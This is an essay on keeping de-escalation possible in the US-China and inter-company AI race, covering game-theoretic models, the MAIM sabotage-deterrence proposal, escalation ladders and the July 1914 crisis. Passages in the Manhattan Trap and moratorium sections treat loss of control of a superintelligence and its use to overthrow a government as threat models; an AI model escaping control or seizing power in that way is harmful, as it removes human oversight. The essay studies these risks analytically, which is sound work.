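# Preserving off-ramps in AI competition: how rival developers and states can keep de-escalation possible

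## What an off-ramp is and when rivals would want one

An off-ramp is a course of action that lets a party in an escalating contest stop or turn back without losing more than it is willing to lose. Diplomats and scholars of war use the term, borrowed from American highway exits, for whatever allows a government to step back before a crisis becomes a war, such as a trade of concessions or wording that both sides can accept. The same need arises in the competition to build more powerful artificial intelligence, where a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to outdo one another, and the US and Chinese governments each want their own side to come out ahead.

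Suppose a company is about to train a model much more capable than any it has built. Its safety staff want six more months to work on ways to control it. The directors would agree to wait if their nearest rival waited too, since neither would then fall behind. But they cannot see inside the rival's data centres, and the rival could easily promise to wait and then train anyway. If they wait and the rival does not, they lose customers, staff and perhaps any say in what comes next. So they train the model. The rival's directors, who would have waited on the same terms, do the same for the same reasons. Two governments would face the same problem, except that their losses would also include national security.

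Most writing on the subject is about the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance, and superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people on nearly all of them.

### Four conditions

The directors in the example wanted an off-ramp but didn't have one. They needed a stopping point that both companies could recognise. A ceiling on the computing power used in a single training run comes closer to this than "being more careful", which fails because each side can claim to be doing it already.

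They would also have needed the practical ability to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call this "capability restraint", a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and point out that much safety work depends on it. For example, a test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use if the developer cannot hold the model back.

The condition the directors felt most keenly is protection from exploitation. Each side needs some assurance that its rival will not use the interval to pull ahead, or that the damage will be bearable if it does. The people who make the decision must also be able to survive it politically. A president answers to voters and a chief executive to investors, and either may lose their job over a retreat even if it serves the country or company well. Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for the lack of another. For example,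 a government that could inspect every data centre its rival owned would still have no off-ramp if its leader expected to lose office by taking it.

### Companies and states

AI companies are competing with each other, and so are the United States and China. American companies lead, and in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", rated the best public models of the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly level. The gap between the two countries is wider but still small. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months. Both comparisons cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house.

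Competition among companies and competition among states each limit what the players in the other can do. A government can promise restraint only to the extent that it can make its companies comply. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps observes that commercial developers now lead the field and often work to different timetables from their governments. Formal models usually leave out this difficulty. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), for example, assume in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that countries guide their firms' choices.

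A company that asks for common limits at home is soon told that they would help China, and companies also make this argument themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also found that outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. American companies could therefore agree on limits among themselves, as they try to do in their 2026 pledges, and still face a Chinese competitor that only a government can bargain with.

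### Why wanting to stop is not enough

Robert Jervis gave the classic account of one obstacle in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, and all of them end up with more weapons without being safer. The problem is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and AI fits that description well. In her essay for Kreps et al., Kreps writes that missile silos can be counted by satellite, but AI progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess.

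Because uncertainty produces miscalculation, Kreps thinks a quick and fairly open advance to AGI might be safer than a long, murky one. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on considerable openness between rivals, which is hard to achieve in a race. She grants that a state may lose out if it discloses information while its rival conceals it.

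James Fearon described a different obstacle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is the commitment problem, in which one or both sides cannot be trusted to keep a deal later, typically after the balance of power has shifted. For example, the United States might sincerely promise never to use a superintelligence to dominate China. But by the time the promise mattered, China would have lost the means to enforce it, and Chinese leaders would know that when they decided whether to accept.

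Better information can ease a security dilemma, because some of the fear comes from misreading the other side. It helps much less with a commitment problem, because a rival that knows exactly what a government intends today may still not know what that government, or its successor, will want once it has the advantage.

### Two games

Whether rivals would want an off-ramp depends heavily on the details, as a simple game shows. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to slow down or race, at the same time and without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below represent how much a side values each outcome, all things considered.

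| Outcome for the side choosing | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down alone | 0 | 0 |

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game, each side does better by slowing if its rival slows (4 against 3) and by racing if its rival races (2 against 0). The choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will slow. Slowing yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance of its rival slowing at 60 per cent will race, though it would much rather that both slowed.

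The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which is now 5. The expected payoff from racing is therefore 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint for every probability *p*. Even a side that is certain its rival will show restraint does better by racing, so both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both showed restraint.

The two games require different off-ramps. In the trust dilemma, it is enough to raise each side's confidence that the other will slow, or to reduce the harm to a side that slows alone. If that side could catch up quickly, so that its payoff was 1 instead of 0, the confidence needed to justify slowing would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither measure helps by itself. The off-ramp has to make racing alone less attractive. For example, a sanction that lowered the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 would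 turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

### Which game the rivals are playing

Much of the dispute over slowing AI is about that one number. Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, derive it from simpler quantities. Two countries each choose a steady or an accelerated path to AGI. The one that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that stays steady while the other accelerates has a probability *x*, less than one half, of arriving first, and if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates against a steady rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

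Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2, and a country that stays steady while its rival accelerates has a one in four chance of arriving first. If both stay steady, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8 minus *c*, where *c* is the shared harm. If *c* is 1, accelerating is better, 7 against 6. If *c* is 3, staying steady is better, 6 against 5. The two cases differ only in how bad the shared risk is, not in the technology or the rivalry.

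The RAND researchers also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. The ordinary profits of steady development then matter, and the temptation to sprint carries less weight when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. In their formula, that weight is about a ninth as large at a 10 per cent chance of arrival as at a 50 per cent chance. This suggests an agreement is easier to keep while the rivals still think AGI is some way off. Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a related set of models that also adds risks that build up over time, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

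A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. If that disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance passes 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Fear of the other side's victory plays no part in this calculation, which is the essay's main reply to people who think such fear makes a race inevitable.

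The reply is correct, but it leaves out how much trust the trust dilemma requires. In the essay's own payoffs, disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. With those payoffs, if the risk of disaster were just above 10 per cent, each side would slow down only if it were almost certain that the other would too. At a 20 per cent risk, it would need to be about 44 per cent confident. Fear of losing does matter here, because if defeat is twice as bad as victory is good, that figure rises to about 55 per cent. The perceived danger therefore has to be higher for agreement to be practicable than for it to be possible.

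Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum face a similar problem. They begin with the race as its advocates see it, a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, then racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet with those numbers, racing still does as well as restraint when the rival holds back, and better when the rival races. Their argument therefore depends on its last step, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

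### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to settle the question by accepting the racers' own premises and working out what follows. They say the argument for an American race to superintelligence needs two assumptions: that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

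The first danger is war. A rival that expects superintelligence to leave it helpless has strong reason to stop the project before it finishes, by sabotage or even a limited attack. Secrecy does not remove this danger. If espionage works, the rival can keep pace by stealing the technology, and if it fails, the rival has more reason to attack. The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for anyone else to keep up, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fall behind. Even if a country built superintelligence to protect liberal democracy and kept it under control, whoever commanded a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow the democratic government at home.

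If all this is right, even racing alone is a bad outcome, and the rivals face a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. They therefore think quite imperfect inspection could support a treaty.

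The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but many people who favour competing with China do not. They want a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman acknowledge need not involve a race to superintelligence. The treaty Katzke and Futerman propose depends on telling these two goals apart. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI by its size. That is more plausible for a secret government programme than for today's leading developers, whose most capable models are also their commercial products.

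### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before selfish states chose to pause. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and pausing makes a state slower. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both sides, while a winner that paused has none. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and the catastrophe is a loss of *C* on the same scale.

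Let *C* be how bad losing control of a superintelligence would be, relative to how good winning would be. According to the paper's formulas, equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Rivals who think losing control would be at least twice as bad as winning would be good are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser of a safe race could keep 30 per cent of the winner's payoff, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8.

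Fearon gives a reason to think the loser would still keep a lot. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is very unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right without rehearsal, and even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. In the same volume, Karl Mueller cautions that leaders' beliefs about AGI will shape their conduct more than its actual capabilities will.

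When both states "pause" in the model, they keep competing at a slower pace until one of them wins safely, so the result supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban. The result also depends on the assumptions that pausing removes all the danger and that both governments put the same value on *C*. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. These show concern, but not that any government rates the danger highly enough to give up a chance of winning.

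### The case for keeping a lead

Opponents of slowing down doubt that restraint could last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a government alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good, so any agreement would tempt both parties to break out of it. The commentator Hunter Ash thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can build a bomb and keep it in reserve as a deterrent, whereas with superintelligence, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". On his view, a country that holds back has nothing to respond with if its rival cheats.

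On this view, a lead offers protection because it discourages a rival from starting a sprint that would probably fail, and gives the leader time to spend on safety without being overtaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reconstruct supporting arguments that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models and may soon have such models helping with their work, so slower AI progress would slow safety research too. They answer that if a race makes AI advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it, while laws, treaties and public debate do not speed up at all.

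Whether a lead makes everyone safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the laggard is. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each side can wait until it understands a technology or deploy it early and risk a disaster for both. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard does not deploy early, and the lead lowers the shared risk. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard deploys early, and the risk would fall if it caught up. A China three months behind looks more like the second case, at least if relations are as hostile as the advocates of racing believe.

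Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the best time for a truce is when rivals are nearly equal, because both then have to take the possibility of losing seriously. A side that is close to winning has reason to continue, but rivals who are level early in the race should call it off if losing would be fatal.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues partly support this. Equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6. If one rival has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same course, the laggard will not join a pause until *C* reaches about 3.6. When *C* is 2, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the laggard would race to overtake it. A lead can thus make its holder willing to stop and the other side less willing, so terms that suit Washington may offer Beijing too little.

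In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to put avoiding disaster first and keep as many choices open for later as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

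## Escalation ladders and the steps that are hard to reverse

A government that wants to keep its choices open has to know which moves would limit them. Cold War strategists tried to work this out by ranking moves by severity. The best-known ranking, in the American strategist Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), is a ladder of 44 rungs from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war. Rivals can use an escalation ladder to work out where they stand and where they could still stop.

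### Kahn's ladder

The bottom rung of Kahn's ladder is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to The Harvard Crimson's (1965) review of the book. The top rung is "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds. The first three rungs are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. The "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold separates them from the traditional crises of rungs four to nine, which include shows of force and military confrontations. After the next threshold, nuclear war is no longer unthinkable, and the rungs include ultimatums, blockades and large conventional wars. The first nuclear weapon goes off at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons on the higher rungs.

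In 1960 Kahn wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it. Then the United States and the Soviet Union got through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 step by step, and he became more hopeful. According to the British magazine Prospect, he chose the image of a ladder partly because people can climb down one as well as up.

He also compared escalation to a lift in a department store with seven floors and a range of options on each. This shows the difference between doing more of the same and doing something new. Daniel Post, who teaches at the US Naval War College, gave Prospect an example from the war in Ukraine. More Russian air sorties would hardly count as escalation, but a Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level.

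Thresholds are natural places to stop because both sides can see them, and each knows that the other can. If a leader offers to fly no more than a hundred sorties a day, the rival will ask why the limit isn't eighty, and will have to count the flights. An offer to keep the fighting inside Ukraine avoids both problems. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn called limits in war artificial, and thought the more artificial ones were clearer and perhaps more reliable.

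A threshold restrains a side much better before that side has crossed it. Kahn warned that states can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it, so each should want to preserve whatever thresholds exist. He also thought de-escalating was harder than escalating, because one side can start a quarrel alone but an agreement usually requires both.

### Schelling on limits and risk

Thomas Schelling, who worked with Kahn at the RAND Corporation, explained how rivals can settle on a limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both choices stood out, and people expected others to notice this, though neither was especially convenient.

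Schelling thought limits in war worked in a similar way. Germany and the Western Allies never used poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Both sides could keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In AI competition, "no attacks on data centres" is a similarly simple rule. A ceiling on computing power is closer to "some gas", since rivals would have to agree on a number and on how to measure it.

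Schelling's other contribution was about risks that neither side fully controls. He imagined two rivals roped together on a slope that grows steeper towards a chasm, where nobody knows exactly how much more dangerous each step is. A leader who would never deliberately jump can still frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Credible Commitments* (Slantchev 2014) lists this manipulation of risk as one of three ways to make a threat believable, along with giving up some freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs.

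The image of a slope usefully corrects that of a ladder, which suggests that a leader can stop safely at any rung. Suppose each confrontation carries a 5 per cent chance of accidental war. Over ten confrontations, the chance of at least one war is about 40 per cent, even if no leader ever chooses to escalate. Rivals therefore need to leave a confrontation while they still control the outcome, and they can lose that control early because of military timetables, as in 1914.

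### Where the ladder misleads

Rivals may rank the same moves differently. Kahn knew this and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from his American one. The historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that strategists have long assumed each side will read the other's signals correctly, and that the Cold War record makes this "very questionable". The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) similarly complained that the Cold War literature relied heavily on rational choice, when people might not choose rationally once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

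Companies make many of the moves in AI competition, which makes it easier for states to misread each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Officials in Beijing might likewise see a new model launch as a step up the escalation ladder when officials in Washington consider it business news.

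Conflicts can also spread to other countries and other disputes. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the path from a small war to a great-power war into stages and multiply the probabilities. Suppose great powers back opposite sides in one regional war in five, one in ten of those wars produces a serious confrontation, and diplomats fail to calm one confrontation in four. One regional war in 200 would then lead to a great-power war. If diplomats failed twice as often, the risk would double. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make diplomats' work harder by leaving governments less time to decide than the hours they had in the Cold War, and by making it harder for them to deny what their proxies are doing.

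Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it is the obvious place where a territorial dispute could become an AI dispute, or the reverse. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over the island.

Cyber operations cause a different problem because they can skip rungs. A state can break into a rival's critical systems without first issuing an ultimatum or moving troops, so the rival gets none of the usual warnings. The rival may not know who attacked it, or even that it was attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* explains that the expected penalty for an attacker is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance that the victim correctly identifies the culprit. If that chance is 30 per cent, more than two-thirds of the deterrent effect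 is lost. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in wars between states that are good at them. So far, states have mostly used cyber operations to do limited damage without starting a war.

### A ladder of sabotage

The most influential ladder for AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state would have strong reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished. But they see this as a possible source of stability, because a government that can foresee the sabotage should not attempt such a project. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine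 of mutual assured destruction.

The escalation ladder in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) starts with covert sabotage, continues through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities, and ends with wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Going step by step is meant to let the other side back down before the next step. The paper recommends that governments spell out this ladder to one another, keep talking about their red lines and allow inspections. It also recommends that states avoid shielding AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation.

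MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side strikes first because the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike. Michael Mazarr therefore says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

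A fairer test is whether MAIM meets the ordinary requirements of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the threatened state must care about costs and benefits.

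### Can states see the red line?

The main candidate for a red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work. Abecassis objects that this line comes at about the last point when a rival could still react. Companies already use AI to help with AI research, and can hand over a little more of it at a time without ever giving rivals a clear reason to respond. An earlier line is also hard to draw, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers often improve a model's abilities considerably after its main training. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do.

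Inspections would help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular because the state making the threat needs inspections to know when to carry it out. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the strategy assumes.

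Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated AI research and superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They add that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid.

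The example shows that a threat can work when whoever makes it leaves the response uncertain. But a national blackout is hard to miss, whereas a state might not notice that a rival had automated its AI research. Vagueness also makes it harder to back down. A leader who does not know what would trigger a response may be frightened into caution, but has no obvious place to stop and no way to show the other side that they have stopped.

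Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and finds this reassuring because no single moment would tempt a state to attack. If he is right, though, there would also be no obvious time to stop.

### Will both sides read an attack the same way?

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters rivals no matter who is responsible. This holds for sabotage as an obstacle, but they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. To get that message, the rival has to realise that its training run failed because of sabotage and not a fault, and work out who objected and to what. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways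 AI could cause deterrence to fail.

The safest steps on the ladder are therefore the least informative, and physical attacks are the only steps nobody could mistake for an accident. Even then, the two sides might disagree about whether the attack was self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. A country whose commercial data centre had just been hit would be unlikely to agree, particularly if hospitals, banks and the armed forces relied on it too.

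Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had made several of these objections in an earlier essay. They doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. They also thought intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a possible case in which a government hears that a rival is hiding its most advanced project, wrongly concludes that the project is in a particular data centre, and fires missiles at the centre.

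Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even without a written strategy, and that an escalation ladder both sides understand should make mistakes less likely. They are right about the temptation, but if both governments adopt sabotage as official policy, each will have more reason to suspect an attack whenever something breaks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

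### Where a damaged project goes

MAIM provides an off-ramp only if a government whose project has been sabotaged would rather negotiate than try again. RAND researchers doubt it would, because a state loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A government that values superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the attempt should, on that basis alone, go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed at least 99% of the time. Leaders who were cautious or feared a wider war would give up sooner. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include that wider war to be strong enough, which makes it much more dangerous.

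Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than cause delay. Developers can restart a disrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

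A government could also move its project out of its rivals' reach. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a state that built one would fall behind. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival which hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually reduce the need for huge data centres, and that AI may help developers defend themselves against hackers. If cyberattacks stopped working, states could threaten a rival's project only with missiles.

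Nuclear history offers some evidence about what governments do after such an attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme it had not had before, though by a slower technical route. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Both attacks delayed the target's nuclear work but left other countries knowing less about it, which is a poor basis for the verified agreement that MAIM is supposed to lead to.

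Delaney estimates the probability of each step, taking China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 per cent that it will then carry out attacks that cause serious delay, and 60 per cent that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that such pressure slows AI by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but Delaney is sympathetic to the argument and still thinks the pressure will probably not achieve this. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country that is behind also has the less violent option of stealing the leader's models.

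Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse, harden and back up their systems so that an attack would achieve little. This would remove much of the incentive to strike first. It would also make AI projects harder to watch, so each side would need some other way to learn what the other is doing.

### Which moves governments and companies can take back

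All these ladders rank moves by severity, but for someone looking for a way out, whether a move can be taken back matters at least as much. The table below lists seven moves in AI competition, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The severity column is a judgement of how hostile a rival government would find each move.

| Move | Severity | Who can reverse it | How fast | What remains afterwards |
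|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech about winning the race | Low | The speaker | A day | A record that rivals and voters can quote |
| Licence rule for chip sales | Medium | The department that issued it | Weeks to months | Buyers' doubts about future supply |
| Export ban | High | The government, or the legislature if the ban is in law | Months to years | The rival's investment in its own chips |
| Data-centre build-out | Low | The owner | Hours to switch off, months to cancel building work | Chips and power connections, ready for use |
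| Military integration | Medium | The armed forces and their suppliers | Months for software, years for weapons | Trained staff, new war plans and the rival's response |
| Attack on a data centre | Extreme | Only the victim, by rebuilding | Days for a lost training run, years for a building | Any deaths, and a precedent |
| Publication of model weights | Low | Nobody, once others have copies | Never | Copies anywhere in the world |

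The two scales diverge most clearly for the move at the bottom of the table, publishing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Publishing them threatens nobody directly, and companies do it to win customers and goodwill, but it is the only move in the table that nobody can undo. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already made.

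An export ban, by contrast, is openly hostile, but the government that imposed it can usually lift it easily. Lifting it may not restore the earlier situation, though, because the other country may no longer want to depend on the same suppliers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and in July the company said officials had promised to grant the licences. Within weeks, the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

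Military integration starts quietly, often with a software contract. Patell and Guest mention that the US Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. A department can cancel such a contract fairly quickly, but changing a weapons system takes far longer. Generous and colleagues note that even modest modifications to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A government responding to a rival's military AI programme could suspend chip licences for ninety days or build AI into its own missile-warning system. The suspension would cause more of an outcry but would be easier to reverse, since the government could end it the following week.

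An attack on a data centre is hard to place on an escalation ladder because some of its effects last much longer than others. Engineers might repair the damage from a cyberattack within days, but the knowledge that one country had attacked another's AI projects would last for decades. Kahn had this kind of loss in mind when he warned about shattered conventions. The attacker could apologise, pay compensation and promise never to do it again, but the victim would decide whether that was enough.

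## Deadlines, speed and advice from machines

Even a move that a government could take back may lead to war if there is no time to discuss it. One side has to make an offer, the other has to consider it and consult its allies, and the first has to hold off until it gets an answer. Holding off carries little risk when not much changes from day to day, but it is dangerous when moving first brings an advantage and the chance to do so will soon pass.

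Suppose a government has proposed a settlement worth 10 to it. If it attacks at once, it can expect 4. If it waits and the rival uses the time to prepare and then refuses, it gets 0. It should wait only if it puts the chance of acceptance above 40 per cent. If the delay did less harm, so that a refusal left it with 3 instead of 0, it should wait at any chance above about 14 per cent. The terms are equally good in both cases, but a government that put the chance of acceptance at 30 per cent would attack in the first case and wait in the second.

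### July 1914

European governments faced a choice of this kind in 1914. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes a growing belief before the war that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Because Russia would take longer to mobilise, the Schlieffen Plan was to send most of the German army west to defeat France before the Russians were ready. Every day that Russia prepared and Germany did not made the plan less likely to work.

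The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 23 July Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum that gave it 48 hours to reply. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, asked for an extension. According to a telegram in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), an official collection of documents, the Austrian foreign minister was at Ischl on the 25th, and the Russian chargé d'affaires in Vienna telegraphed the request because he could not get there in time. Austria refused, and broke off relations with Serbia that evening although Serbia had accepted most of the demands.

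The great powers had usually settled such crises by conference and mediation, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, hoped to do so again. Germany turned him down. Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War* that the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was already drafting a demand on 26 July that Belgium let German troops through.

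The most promising off-ramp was the "Halt in Belgrade". Austrian troops would occupy the Serbian capital, which lay just across the border, and stop there while the powers negotiated. Austria could say it had punished Serbia, and Serbia would survive. Rauchensteiner writes that Kaiser Wilhelm II suddenly found the idea worth considering on 28 July. But Austria declared war on Serbia that same day, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not send a version of the proposal to Vienna until late that evening.

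Everyone could recognise Belgrade as a stopping point, but Rauchensteiner asks who would have guaranteed that the other powers would stand by while Austrian troops held the city. Timing was also a problem, because the Austrian army did not expect to be ready to invade until about 12 August.

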